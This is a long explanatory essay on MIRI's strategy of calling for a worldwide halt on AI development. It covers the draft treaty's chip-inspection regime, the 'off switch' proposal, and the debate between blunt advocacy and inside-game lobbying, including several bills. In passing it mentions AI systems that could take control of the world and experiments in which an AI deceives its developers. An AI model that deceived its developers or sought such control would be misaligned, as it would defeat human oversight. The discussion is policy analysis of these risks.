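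Inspectors can enforce a ceiling only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of AI chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities it had declared to the other members. The owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely.

The number sixteen was chosen because someone could hide a group of H100s that small, but would need a long time to train a forbidden model with it. Under realistic but optimistic assumptions, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that speed they need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴.

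Scher and colleagues propose several overlapping checks, so that a country would have to defeat all of them to cheat:

- **In data centres**, resident inspectors would use tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training needs far more communication between chips than running a finished model does.
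- **In chip factories**, inspectors would follow each AI chip from manufacture to installation. This is feasible because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them.
- **Among researchers**, officials would interview people who had worked on forbidden subjects and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.
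- **At suspected secret sites**, a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a formal demand. American and Chinese intelligence services would also keep looking for violations on their own.

The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues concede is controversial and normally a bad idea. They include the restriction because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. By one estimate, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁴ FLOP using only about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the level at which monitoring starts. A treaty that limited only computing power would have to keep lowering its thresholds until inspectors were checking home computers. Top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, so governments might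 be able to track most of the people able to do the banned research.

An Executive Council, at first made up only of the United States and China, would govern the treaty. Its decisions, including those to inspect suspected sites, would require consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. Each would still have its spies, satellites and resident inspectors, but the veto would weaken the treaty where the two countries have most reason to distrust each other, over undeclared sites on the other's territory.

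If a country broke the rules, the others would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its AI projects or destroy its chips by military action. The military option puts the airstrike from Yudkowsky's TIME article into legal form and adds conditions. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, could not take territory, and would face a review afterwards. Members would agree in advance not to treat a justified strike as aggression. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips, and the others could still act against it later.

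The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift it once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and agreed on which methods work. They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, though advances in AI could undermine it. The political will does not yet exist, they say, and Duleba's strategy was meant to create it.

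### The off switch

While MIRI worked towards a shutdown, Duleba made what she called "a less dramatic request", that governments and AI companies install the off switch. She defined it in a footnote as advance planning, international controls on computing power that would be sufficient to halt any dangerous AI development, and streamlined procedures for using them. MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) listed the shutdown and the off switch as the two things MIRI would argue for.

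Building the off switch would mean putting in place much of what a halt requires without yet imposing the limits. Scher and colleagues list measures that governments could begin immediately, such as locating AI chips, developing chips whose location and use officials can check remotely, and setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials. A minister could support these measures without believing that AI will kill everyone, since even one who thinks the chance is 2% might want to be able to stop.

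The off switch keeps a choice open, but on MIRI's own view only for a while, because it becomes less useful the longer governments wait to use it. As chips spread to more places and algorithms improve, forbidden training becomes easier to hide. A finished model that could cause a catastrophe would also make the controls much harder to design, because inspectors would have to monitor how people used it as well as look for new training runs. And since nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, a government that planned to stop at the last safe moment would have no good way of recognising it.

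### The chain from a message to a treaty

Duleba described MIRI's audiences, its tone, its channels and its products under separate headings. When put in order, they form a chain of five links:

1. MIRI states its full view of the danger and the remedy.
2. Policymakers, their advisers and voters hear it.
3. Some of them come to believe it.
4. Their belief makes drastic laws possible where ordinary bargaining would dilute them.
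5. The major powers agree on a halt and enforce it.

MIRI controlled the first link in the chain almost entirely. The rest of the chain depends on one of Duleba's three reasons for speaking bluntly, which was that only the full message would motivate measures this large.

Policymakers and their staff were the main audience, because policymakers can pass the laws MIRI wanted. But reaching them individually is expensive, and Duleba thought some of them lacked the background to check MIRI's claims or even reason deeply about them. MIRI therefore also wanted to reach the advisers they turn to, especially those who think clearly about risk and have experience in national security. People in that field often have to prepare for attacks that may never come, and may be less likely to dismiss a danger because it is unprecedented. MIRI neither expected nor thought it needed to convince most of the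 people governments recognise as AI experts.

Public demand for regulation makes regulation more likely because elected politicians want to please voters. Duleba thought it would help a good deal just to have a shutdown among the options people were discussing, and she did not claim that it had to be popular.

MIRI planned mostly introductory material for these three groups, but it kept a fourth audience of deeply technical readers. They were its strongest advocates, and Duleba thought they were the least likely to be won over by a charismatic opposing campaign. More important to her, they could find mistakes, and she wanted MIRI to put itself "on trial" before people able to hold it to a high standard. This was a sensible precaution, because MIRI would soon spend most of its time addressing people who could not easily tell whether it was wrong.

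To reach all these people, MIRI had tried opinion pieces, podcasts and interviews with newspapers, magazines and radio. Duleba could not tell which worked best, so she planned to continue with all of them. She divided MIRI's output into "rock" content, such as a website or a book, which would stay useful for years, and "wave" content, mostly interviews and social media, which responded to the news and was soon out of date.

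Each kind was supposed to lead people to the other. Someone might first hear about extinction risk on a talk show, look MIRI up, and become more worried after reading its website or a book. They might then follow MIRI on social media and see regular reminders of the subject. Duleba called these fairly standard tactics, but mapping them helped her see where MIRI might be losing people. For example, a good interview would achieve little if curious viewers then found only essays written for specialists.

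She found work to do almost everywhere and chose to start with rock content: a new website, a short book, and an online reference for complications the book would have to leave out. MIRI had to choose because its communications team had started the year with two people. In December 2024, a team member wrote in a comment on Roko's Effective Altruism Forum post that rock content was still taking more of the effort.

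Duleba also asked MIRI's existing readers to help with the second link by raising the danger with friends and family, finding out where people got stuck, and voting with AI in mind. She was more interested in how people had actually reacted to MIRI's material than in guesses about how they might react.

### What MIRI declined to do

Duleba ruled out three activities that might have strengthened the chain. The first was grassroots campaigning, including protests. She thought it did not suit MIRI's strengths and other groups were making progress on it, though some MIRI staff attended protests as individuals. This left a gap between the second link and the fourth, because voters who agree with MIRI put no pressure on politicians until they write a letter, join a march or change their vote. In December, MIRI (2024) described its new focus as informing policymakers and the public and "attempting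 to mobilize a response", but it still depended on other groups for much of the organising.

MIRI also did not plan to build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. Again, Duleba said that others were better placed to do this, and she supported their efforts to show early forms of dangerous abilities. She also said that the abilities MIRI feared most could not really be demonstrated until it was too late. Researchers cannot safely demonstrate an AI that is able to take control of the world, so MIRI had to persuade people by argument about a system that did not exist, which is considerably harder than showing them a real one.

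Finally, MIRI did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous. He was already a bottleneck, because so much depended on his time, energy and endurance. A campaign with one well-known face also suffers when that person is unpopular. Duleba expected his profile to grow anyway as the public paid more attention to AI, but she hoped to find another spokesperson in whom MIRI could invest heavily. But MIRI's most widely read work had appeared under Yudkowsky's name, and nobody else had yet shown they could attract the same attention.

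### Why hearing may not lead to belief

The TIME article had already shown that MIRI could get public attention, at least for a week. Persuading people was harder, and the discussion under MIRI's post opened with an example. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who had followed MIRI's arguments for years, praised the strategy for its honesty but rejected both MIRI's estimate of the danger and its call for a shutdown. He put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at 10–20%, and believed that several people at MIRI put it above 80% if there was no global pause.

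Barnett complained that MIRI rarely predicted anything that would happen before the catastrophe, so outsiders had no way to test its theory in time. One commenter replied that people can predict some outcomes without knowing the steps in between, just as they know a strong chess program will beat a human even though they can't foresee each move. Barnett answered that this comparison takes for granted that humans and AI are opponents in a game with one winner, and that the AI wants to win.

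Daniel Kokotajlo, who makes detailed forecasts about AI and had discussed the matter with Barnett in person, had a better reply. He argued that MIRI's theory and more optimistic theories predict much the same events until it is basically too late, so optimists cannot claim that the lack of a test favours them. He thought MIRI was better than the average intellectual at committing to predictions, though not the best. This is a fair defence of MIRI, but it does not help a senator who has to choose between the theories. If events cannot settle the matter in time, the senator will probably ask experts, and MIRI did not expect to persuade most of them.

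Barnett's position also suggests that a person can take the danger seriously and still oppose a halt. He expected AI to reduce deaths greatly and make the world much richer, and he cared about people alive now, most of whom he thought would die before those benefits arrived if there were a halt. He also doubted that a pause would make AI safer, because he thought the main risks would come long after people had gradually handed control to AI systems, and that nobody could solve those problems in advance. He thought a global pause might even increase the risk, because enforcing it would require so much centralised power.

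Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the treaty's powers, but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control it. They also write that even a 10% chance of extinction should motivate a halt, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against much smaller and less likely disasters. Barnett accepted that the chance was at least 10% but still did not favor a halt. MIRI therefore also has to persuade people that a halt would reduce the danger and be worth the sacrifices it required.

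### Must lawmakers understand the danger?

Duleba made her boldest claim about the fourth link, writing that policymakers will adopt sufficiently strict laws and uphold them "if and only if" they grasp that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. This means both that lawmakers who do not understand the danger will not act strongly enough and that those who understand it will.

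The history of arms control gives some reason to doubt the first. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan and other naval powers agreed to limits that forced them to scrap dozens of large warships. They could accept this without believing that battleships would end humanity, because an arms race at sea was expensive and their rivals were giving up ships too. Scher and colleagues at MIRI make a similar point about AI, writing that people who do not fear misaligned AI may still support a halt because it would also guard against mass unemployment, misuse and instability between countries.

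MIRI could reply that a naval treaty did not have to be permanent. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed two years later. A halt in AI might have to last for decades without a single serious failure, and governments that joined only to save jobs might abandon it once AI seemed likely to make them rich. So lawmakers may be able to begin a halt without understanding the danger, but it would probably last longer if they understood it.

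Nuclear weapons are a harder case for the claim that understanding leads to strong enough laws. Governments knew well what these weapons could do by 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They did not ban underground tests, at least partly because these were difficult to detect, and more fear of the weapons would not have made detection easier.

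The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, opens by describing the devastation that nuclear war would bring to all mankind. It now has 191 parties, and Scher and colleagues note that people generally credit it with limiting the number of nuclear states. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining. North Korea joined, withdrew, and tested a weapon in 2006, and sanctions did not make it stop. Ignorance is unlikely to explain these decisions, since a government may want a bomb because it understands how destructive one is.

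MIRI answers that a superintelligence built with present methods, unlike a nuclear weapon, would kill its owner as well as its owner's enemies. Scher and colleagues call the race "lose-lose" and describe the advantage of cheating as an illusion. If every government believed this, none would have a reason to cheat, and AI might be easier to control than nuclear weapons.

That answer works only if governments accept the whole argument. If MIRI convinces a president that superintelligence would be immensely powerful, but the president still thinks good engineers could control it, MIRI has given the president a reason to want it first. The advisers MIRI most wanted to reach are also the ones most used to thinking about what rivals might gain. MIRI had kept quiet in the past for fear that talking about AI's power would make others hurry to build it, and plain speech does not remove that risk.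 It does at least give listeners the argument about control along with the argument about power.

Even complete understanding might not be enough if each leader doubts that the others share it. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. Two presidents could reason the same way, so each would need to know that the other was stopping. This is why so much of the draft treaty concerns inspection.

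"If and only if" is therefore too strong in both directions. More plausibly, wide understanding would make a lasting halt considerably more likely, provided that governments could also check on one another. This weaker claim is still enough to justify trying to inform them.

### How the links multiply

Every step in the chain has to happen, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each estimated assuming the earlier ones have happened. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

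| Link | Invented probability | Chance for the whole chain if this link alone gains ten points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. MIRI states its full view | 100% | no room to improve |
| 2. The right people hear it | 60% | 0.84% |
| 3. Enough of them believe it | 30% | 0.96% |
| 4. Belief produces drastic law | 40% | 0.90% |
| 5. Major powers agree and enforce | 10% | 1.44% |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.72%, although no single link is hopeless. Adding ten percentage points to the last link, the weakest, would raise the total most, doubling it. But that link depends far more on the US and Chinese governments than on MIRI, a small nonprofit. If MIRI made certain that everyone who mattered heard its message, the total would rise only to 1.2%.

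The main attraction of MIRI's strategy is that the links may affect one another, which these sums leave out. Suppose a blunt message convinces fewer people than a moderate one but convinces them more thoroughly. The third link falls from 30% to 10%. But lawmakers who are afraid for their children bargain less, so the fourth rises to 80%, and equally frightened leaders find it easier to agree with their rivals, so the fifth rises to 40%. The total is then about 1.9%, more than twice what it was. If the fear stays within one country and the fifth link remains at 10%, the total is about 0.5%, which is lower than before. On these numbers, the case for bluntness depends on whether strong belief in one country makes agreement with its rival more likely.

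A chain also makes success look less likely than it is when there are other ways to reach the same end. Governments might agree to a halt after an accident, or because of unemployment, without MIRI having persuaded them. Scher and colleagues also outline a gradual route, as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and shared information, then warn each other before large training runs, and test inspection methods before accepting any limits. Scher and colleagues think this resembles how countries have reached past arms control agreements, and that governments could start before they have the will for a full halt.

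Duleba wanted to shatter the Overton window, but the first steps of this gradual route are well inside it. The two approaches are compatible if the early steps build the means to enforce a later halt, as the off switch is supposed to do. But governments might stop after the hotlines and declarations, believing they had dealt with the problem, which is the kind of compromise Duleba was trying to avoid.

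## Plain speaking compared with inside-game advocacy

In Duleba's first year at MIRI, several people advised her to make its message more diplomatic. They told her that MIRI should stay well inside the Overton window and preserve its credibility by not sounding weird. She thought they meant well but mistook MIRI's staff for newcomers who did not know how politics worked. She wrote that MIRI had considered their approach and chosen a different one.

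Her advisers were describing inside-game advocacy, which many other groups concerned about AI already practised. These groups and MIRI disagree partly about how people react. A senator who hears that AI will probably kill her children may start to worry, or she may stop returning calls. She may also become more or less willing to listen to the next visitor, who only wants a rule on safety reports.

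### Three reasons for bluntness

MIRI's communications strategy gave three reasons for speaking plainly, one of which was that hardly anyone else did. Duleba wrote that many people in more pragmatic organisations agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a watered-down version of their views. She saw "a void at the candid end of the communication spectrum" that MIRI was well placed to fill.

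This reason is about what one more organisation can add. If fifty groups already lobby for reporting rules, another will change little, while the first group to ask openly for a halt adds something new to the debate. MIRI could believe this and still think the fifty groups were doing useful work. But speaking plainly adds less as more groups do it, and this argument gives the fifty no reason to change their approach.

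Duleba also thought that audiences were numb to ordinary politics and knew when someone was manipulating them. She compared political talk to kayfabe, the custom in professional wrestling of treating staged fights as real. She wrote that MIRI had given up performing, so people would see it for what it was. She accepted that some people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it for a while, but expected its reputation for honesty to survive.

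That is more plausible for voters than for professionals. A Senate aide knows that lobbyists usually ask for less than they want, and probably does not feel deceived. Many politicians have also built careers on sounding blunt, so listeners cannot judge a speaker's honesty from tone alone.

Duleba thought the most important reason for speaking plainly was probably that only the full message could motivate a measure as large as a halt. An official who thinks of AI as a consumer safety problem will look for a consumer safety remedy, which would be smaller than a halt. If Duleba was right, the pragmatic groups will fail to prevent extinction however many laws they help pass.

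MIRI's plain speaking means being open about both the danger and the remedy, but an advocate can do that and still make a small request. A lobbyist could tell a senator, without hiding anything, that AI may kill everyone, that she would prefer a worldwide halt, and that she has come to discuss a bill on audits. MIRI does much the same when it says that it wants a shutdown and asks for an off switch in the meantime. Duleba's point about manipulation is therefore a good objection to advocates who conceal their views but a weak one to those who openly ask for a first step.

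### Soares's case for courage

In mid-2025, shortly before he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares used MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* to urge everyone who feared AI to say so loudly and often, perhaps especially if they worked in policy. Duleba had presented MIRI's bluntness as an addition to other groups' work, but Soares wrote that softened messages were useless at best and had probably done harm.

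Soares used "courage" to refer to the content of a message, not its tone, and he acknowledged that people who seem arrogant can provoke a backlash. He thought that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so if someone mentions extinction as though it were an embarrassing belief, others will treat it as one. He advised advocates to remember that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies had voiced the same concern.

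Soares's main example was SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that some of his friends helped draft. He had advised them to say much more about extinction and to ask for stronger regulation. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. One of the friends concluded that Soares's advice had been wrong, because the bill was already slightly too controversial and might have become law if it had required a little less.

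Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz had said regulation would put the United States behind China, and that J.D. Vance had said it would entrench the existing companies. Soares took this to mean that politicians saw the bill as interference with a normal industry. He described the bill as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports, and thought it seemed "fishy" for people who expected everyone to die to ask for so little. His description understates the bill, which would also have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely.

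Soares admitted that he and his friend could each reconcile the veto with what they already believed. Newsom's signing of SB 53 in September 2025 did not settle their disagreement either. The law, a milder one from the same state senator, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The friend's theory predicted that a weaker bill could pass. But a company can obey SB 53 and still build a superintelligence, so Soares could reply that, to get it passed, its supporters had given up most of what they needed.

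Soares had some evidence that courage worked. At one dinner with an elected official, the boldest thing other guests would say was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and that this could start within three years. Soares and Yudkowsky also asked roughly seven national security professionals to comment on their book, which does not soften its claims. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one did not have time.

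These results are encouraging, but the sample is small and unusual. Praising a book is much less risky for an expert than voting for a halt would be for a politician, and most of the elected officials approached declined to comment. The endorsements surprised Soares's friend enough to slightly change their view of the Overton window. The friend also pointed out that courage might work in 2025 even if it would have failed in 2023, when work on SB 1047 began.

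Several members of Congress praised the book in private, but at the time none would do so publicly. It is hard to tell from private praise how close they are to speaking out. Suppose that ten members fear superintelligence. One will say so alone, another will speak after one colleague has, a third after two, and so on up to the last, who waits for nine. Once the first speaks, all the others follow in turn. But if the member who was waiting for one colleague decides to wait for two, nobody follows the first, even though private opinion is unchanged. Plain speech from outsiders could help by reducing the number of colleagues each member waits for.

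Some people who discussed Soares's essay doubted that cowardice was common. Advocates may sound cautious because they are unsure, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 25% hides nothing by not saying that everyone will die. Even if everyone concerned about AI followed Soares's advice to say what they believed, many would still sound more moderate than MIRI.

### Talking about something else

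A different tactic is for advocates who mainly worry about superintelligence to campaign on more familiar dangers, such as lost jobs, bioterrorism or the water that data centres use. Soares objected to this in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an answer on the book's companion website. He thought that listeners would notice something odd about the arguments, and that there might be too little time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to extinction.

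His more persuasive objection was that the remedies differ. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a virus would not stop a company from training an AI more capable than its staff. Soares wrote that he had watched acquaintances bring the bioterrorism argument to policymakers for years without getting anything that would prevent superintelligence. He granted that the remedies sometimes overlap. American limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, for example, were mainly a response to military competition, but they give officials practice in tracking chips, which an off switch would need.

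The substitute message can also make matters worse. In the discussion under the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), a MIRI staff member argued that warnings about bad people using superintelligence invite the reply that good people should build it first. A government that accepts the warning has a reason to race. This is a serious problem for anyone who talks about misuse only because it sounds more respectable. Many advocates really do worry most about misuse, and the argument doesn't accuse them of dishonesty, though they too might encourage a race.

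### The case for working inside

Advocates of the inside game point out that policymakers have little time. A congressional aide may have only a few minutes for AI and usually cannot check a technical claim. The aide has to rely on signs of credibility, such as whether other experts agree and whether the advocate's previous advice was sound. Aides also risk their own standing when they pass a proposal on to their bosses. A group that has been useful on small matters may get a call when someone is drafting an important clause, but it can lose that access by making a single request that sounds absurd.

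*The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) disputed this picture. Gabriel Alfour designed a plan for ControlAI, a campaign group, to address the risk of extinction from superintelligence. He wrote that most policymakers had never heard of that risk, and that policy groups worried about respectability because they wrongly thought the hard part was persuasion. If he is right, advocates wasted many meetings by carefully avoiding the subject. Alfour was defending his own plan, but his argument is a reminder that advocates can seek access to lawmakers and still speak plainly to them.

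Advocates of the inside game also argue that small victories accumulate. A modest law may do some good at once, and it also makes the next one easier to pass. Once an agency has staff, a budget and a legal right to information, opponents have to work to take these away. Advocates call this a ratchet. They say the most effective people in Washington tend to look for such gains and seldom start with their ideal policy and then compromise.

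In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) gave a version of this case that would require even less of industry. They argued that making AI safer need not slow it down, because some policies reduce risk without meaningfully affecting innovation. They wrote that governments should avoid overregulating in the short term while building up their ability to govern AI. This resembles MIRI's off switch, since both would prepare governments to act later, but the controls that an off switch requires would noticeably affect the industry.

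Inside-game advocates also fear that an extreme request can discredit moderate ones. They think the Overton window metaphor hides this risk, because it leads people to expect that an extreme request will widen the range of acceptable proposals rather than narrow it. A policymaker who hears a proposal that sounds mad may decide that everyone concerned about AI is unreasonable. The proposal can also rouse opponents who would have ignored a smaller one. Critics of MIRI often mention Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes.

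Wei Dai, who had argued with MIRI about alignment since at least 2011, raised a related concern even though he favoured something like a pause. He put the chance of losing most of the future's value through failed alignment at about half, but he thought MIRI was overconfident about how hard alignment was. He warned in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* discussion that if the next few years brought progress, or something policymakers could not tell from progress, MIRI would lose credibility, and its mistake could also taint everyone else who wanted a pause.

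MIRI's staff replied that they said what they believed, and that if they were wrong, people should trust MIRI less and trust the groups that had been right more. That is an honest way for MIRI to treat its own reputation, but it does not help a group that never claimed alignment was nearly impossible and still loses its audience if MIRI's claim turns out to be wrong.

A better reply to the fear of discrediting moderates is that opponents of regulation will call almost any rule extreme, because it serves their interests. Supporters of SB 1047 weakened the bill and still faced that accusation. Advocates of moderation may therefore find that it protects them less than they hope. Still, people are more likely to believe the accusation when opponents can support it with a quote.

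Finally, many important decisions never reach a legislature. Companies decide how long to test a model before releasing it, and officials decide which tests to request. People they trust can influence both decisions. For example, some safety researchers helped AI companies develop voluntary safety policies, while MIRI criticised such policies as far too weak. Insiders can answer that a weak policy a company follows this year protects people better than an unsigned treaty.

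An adviser who wants to keep their access, though, has a reason to leave out whatever the people they advise would least like to hear. Outsiders also find it hard to check what such advisers achieve. If a company delays a model after a private conversation, only a few people know whether the conversation was the cause.

### The dissent within MIRI

The notes to the January 2024 update record a dissent from "Lisa", a MIRI staff member who preferred a strategy with more technical research and less public argument. The update thanks only one Lisa, Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) lists as manager of its research program.

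Thiergart agreed that MIRI could contribute to communications and policy in the short term, but she thought its longer-term advantage lay in research. She wanted it to hire more people to run experiments and take measurements on real AI systems. She also wanted the research to support regulation. A law that forbids dangerous models needs a test for "dangerous", and in 2024 nobody had a scientifically sound one. She thought developing such measures should be a priority for at least a year or two.

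She would have addressed regulators, government scientific advisers, and decision-makers at AI companies. She thought technical arguments that these readers could check were more urgent than public communication based on philosophical arguments. She expected more from changing minds at the companies and building agreement among researchers than from hoping for major regulation within one to three years.

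The two positions are more compatible than they may appear. Thiergart was not asking MIRI to soften its views. An experiment in which an AI deceives its developers can support a very blunt conclusion and give a sceptical adviser evidence to examine. Experiments can show only early signs of the abilities MIRI feared most, so MIRI would still have to explain the rest plainly.

MIRI adopted part of her proposal. By May 2024, it listed technical governance research ahead of alignment research among its priorities. Technical governance research is the study of how governments could limit AI and check that others comply.

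### What experiments found

The debate over whether radicals help or harm moderates is older than AI. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested its influence in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. One experiment was about animal rights, and the other, which they had registered in advance, was about the climate movement.

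Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group in the same movement whose agenda or tactics varied. Support for the moderates rose when the other group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, but a radical agenda did not have this effect. The radical tactics made the moderates seem less radical by comparison, and participants identified with them more.

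The result weakens the general claim that extremists hurt their moderate allies, since here even violence helped the moderates. But it does not show that MIRI helps them. MIRI pursues a radical aim through books, interviews and meetings, so it lacks the radical tactics that produced the effect. The airstrikes in Yudkowsky's article are also part of the aim, because he wanted governments to use force under a treaty and was not asking activists to break the law.

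The result may also be hard to apply to Washington. The participants could see that the two groups were different, but a busy senator may not know which AI groups want a halt and which want audits, and a lobbyist opposed to both has an incentive to blur the difference. The experiments also measured public support, not how legislators behave.

Even a clear benefit to moderates would matter to MIRI only if the moderates' success made a halt more likely. Anchoring, the tendency of a first figure to pull later estimates towards it, raises the same problem. MIRI's call for a total halt might make a limit on the largest training runs seem reasonable, which is the kind of compromise Duleba distrusted.

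Critics often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from damage AI already does, such as repeating human prejudice in decisions about jobs or loans. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

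Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. The first finding agrees with the Existential Risk Observatory's much smaller 2023 surveys. The second suggests that MIRI is not drawing public concern away from groups that work on present-day problems. Legislators may be different, because a committee that spends its only hearing on extinction cannot also use it to discuss discrimination in hiring.

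Hoes and Gilardi also found that people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. This favours advocates of smaller measures, who can begin with what voters already care about. MIRI has to change people's priorities as well as inform them. The experiments are a fair guide to how someone might react to first seeing a headline about MIRI, but they do not show how people respond to a whole book, or whether greater concern leads to support for a halt.

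### One bill, judged both ways

The two approaches differ in what they would count as progress.

| | Plain speaking | Inside-game advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Policymakers, their advisers and the public | Officials, legislators' staff and company leaders |
| Request | A worldwide halt, or at least an off switch | A measure that could pass soon |
| Compromise | Acceptable only if the result could still stop dangerous AI | The usual way to get anything done |
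| Measure of success | People understand the danger and governments agree to a halt | Laws, budgets and changes in company policy |
| Way of failing | Policymakers ignore the message, or hold it against other groups too | Laws pass but do not prevent a catastrophe |

Inside-game groups can count their victories every year, though these may turn out not to matter. MIRI is seeking one very large change and may see little sign of it until shortly before it happens, so its staff could work for years without knowing whether they were succeeding slowly or failing.

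A bill from June 2026 illustrates the difference. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which offered supporters of regulation a system of federal audits in exchange for limits on state law. *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Shakeel Hashim's article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, judged it the best and most serious AI safety bill so far.

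The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, would receive a firm legal basis and $100 million a year. It would license independent auditors, and every frontier AI developer would have to hire one for regular audits. The auditor would check whether the company followed its own safety plan and whether the plan was adequate against catastrophic risks. If the plan was inadequate, the auditor would say what the company should do instead.

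In return, states would be barred for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though they could still regulate deployment. Obernolte and Trahan presented this as a narrow limit. Hashim reported that many people disagreed, and that the clause might override some state child safety laws without properly replacing them.

An inside-game advocate would see the federal draft as a good example of the ratchet. California's SB 53 required companies to publish safety plans. Illinois legislators then passed a bill, SB 315, under which auditors would check whether companies followed their plans. The federal draft would have auditors judge the plans themselves. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued that the draft was worth accepting despite its drawbacks because it would begin to build the federal institutions needed to govern AI. Waiting for a Democratic Congress to write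 a better bill would cause delay.

But the limit on state law would also stop further progress in the states, which had produced the earlier advances. Transformer noted that attempts at the federal level had so far won nothing. For three years, any stronger rule on development would have to come from Congress. So people who agreed entirely on working by compromise still disagreed about this one.

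Duleba's strategy suggests instead judging the law by whether it would let the government stop a dangerous training run. The text released in June apparently would not, because a company could decline to follow its auditor's recommendations. An aide to Trahan told Hashim that the final bill would require companies to do whatever the auditor considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. An auditor who found no adequate safeguard might then be able to stop a company from going ahead. But companies would hire their own auditors, and an auditor known for stopping projects might find few clients.

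An American auditor also could not stop a company in China. By MIRI's standard, the draft would supply some parts of an off switch, mainly an office with money and experts with access to the companies, but not international agreements or control over chips.

The limit on state law would hinder MIRI less than it would hinder a child-safety campaigner, since no state can impose a worldwide halt. But three years is a long time for MIRI. If the bill had become law in 2026, the limit would have lasted for about half the time left before 2032, the median date for general AI in its researchers' 2023 poll.

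A plain speaker could still support the bill, provided they also told Congress that it would not prevent extinction, since legislators might otherwise mistake it for a solution. An inside-game group could count the bill's passage as a success even if supporters had promoted it as a way to help American business and no legislator had learned anything about superintelligence. MIRI might gain more from a bill that failed after a serious public argument about whether AI could kill everyone.

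The draft's immediate prospects were poor in any case. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders in the House were reportedly sceptical too. Neither objection had much to do with how dangerous AI is. A compromise meant to attract both parties was struggling to satisfy either, which counts somewhat against the view that moderation gets laws passed. A bill for a halt would have met the same party rivalry and much stronger opposition from the industry.

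## New leadership and a communications staff, 2023 to early 2025

MIRI decided to speak plainly to the whole world before it had many communications staff. At the start of 2024, its communications team consisted of Duleba and Bensinger. MIRI had changed its leaders in 2023 and spent much of 2024 hiring and training, so the public heard less from it in 2024 than in 2023.

### A new chief executive

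Malo Bourgon had worked at MIRI longer than anyone except Yudkowsky. In February 2023 MIRI began trying him out as chief executive in place of Nate Soares. It made the change official in June and public in October, in *Announcing MIRI’s new CEO and leadership team*. Soares became president and kept his seat on the board, which Bourgon did not join. Yudkowsky became the board's chair. MIRI explained that his views already carried great weight in its strategy and that giving him the title was more honest.

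Soares gave two reasons for handing over to Bourgon. Bourgon had run MIRI from day to day for many years, so the change mostly recognised what he was already doing. During the pandemic, for example, he had found a house in the country for staff who wanted to avoid cities, and got it running smoothly. Soares also wrote that, after the low morale of recent years, growing awareness of AI had opened new social and political possibilities, and he thought Bourgon was better placed to take advantage of many of them.

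One reader asked why MIRI would formalise the existing arrangement if morale was so poor. Bourgon answered that Soares had still been in charge and had shaped the culture, even while Bourgon took on more of the work. Bourgon thought he managed people better than Soares did, and hoped to "rally the troops". The reader also doubted that leaders helped anyone by showing despair. Another commenter replied that optimists had kept failing to take in the argument until somebody was extremely blunt.

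Both of them may have been right, because bluntness affects outsiders and employees differently. A senator may need to hear only once that the situation is dire, but MIRI's staff heard it from their leaders for years and had to keep working. Bourgon had to raise their spirits without asking them to pretend the odds were better than they believed.

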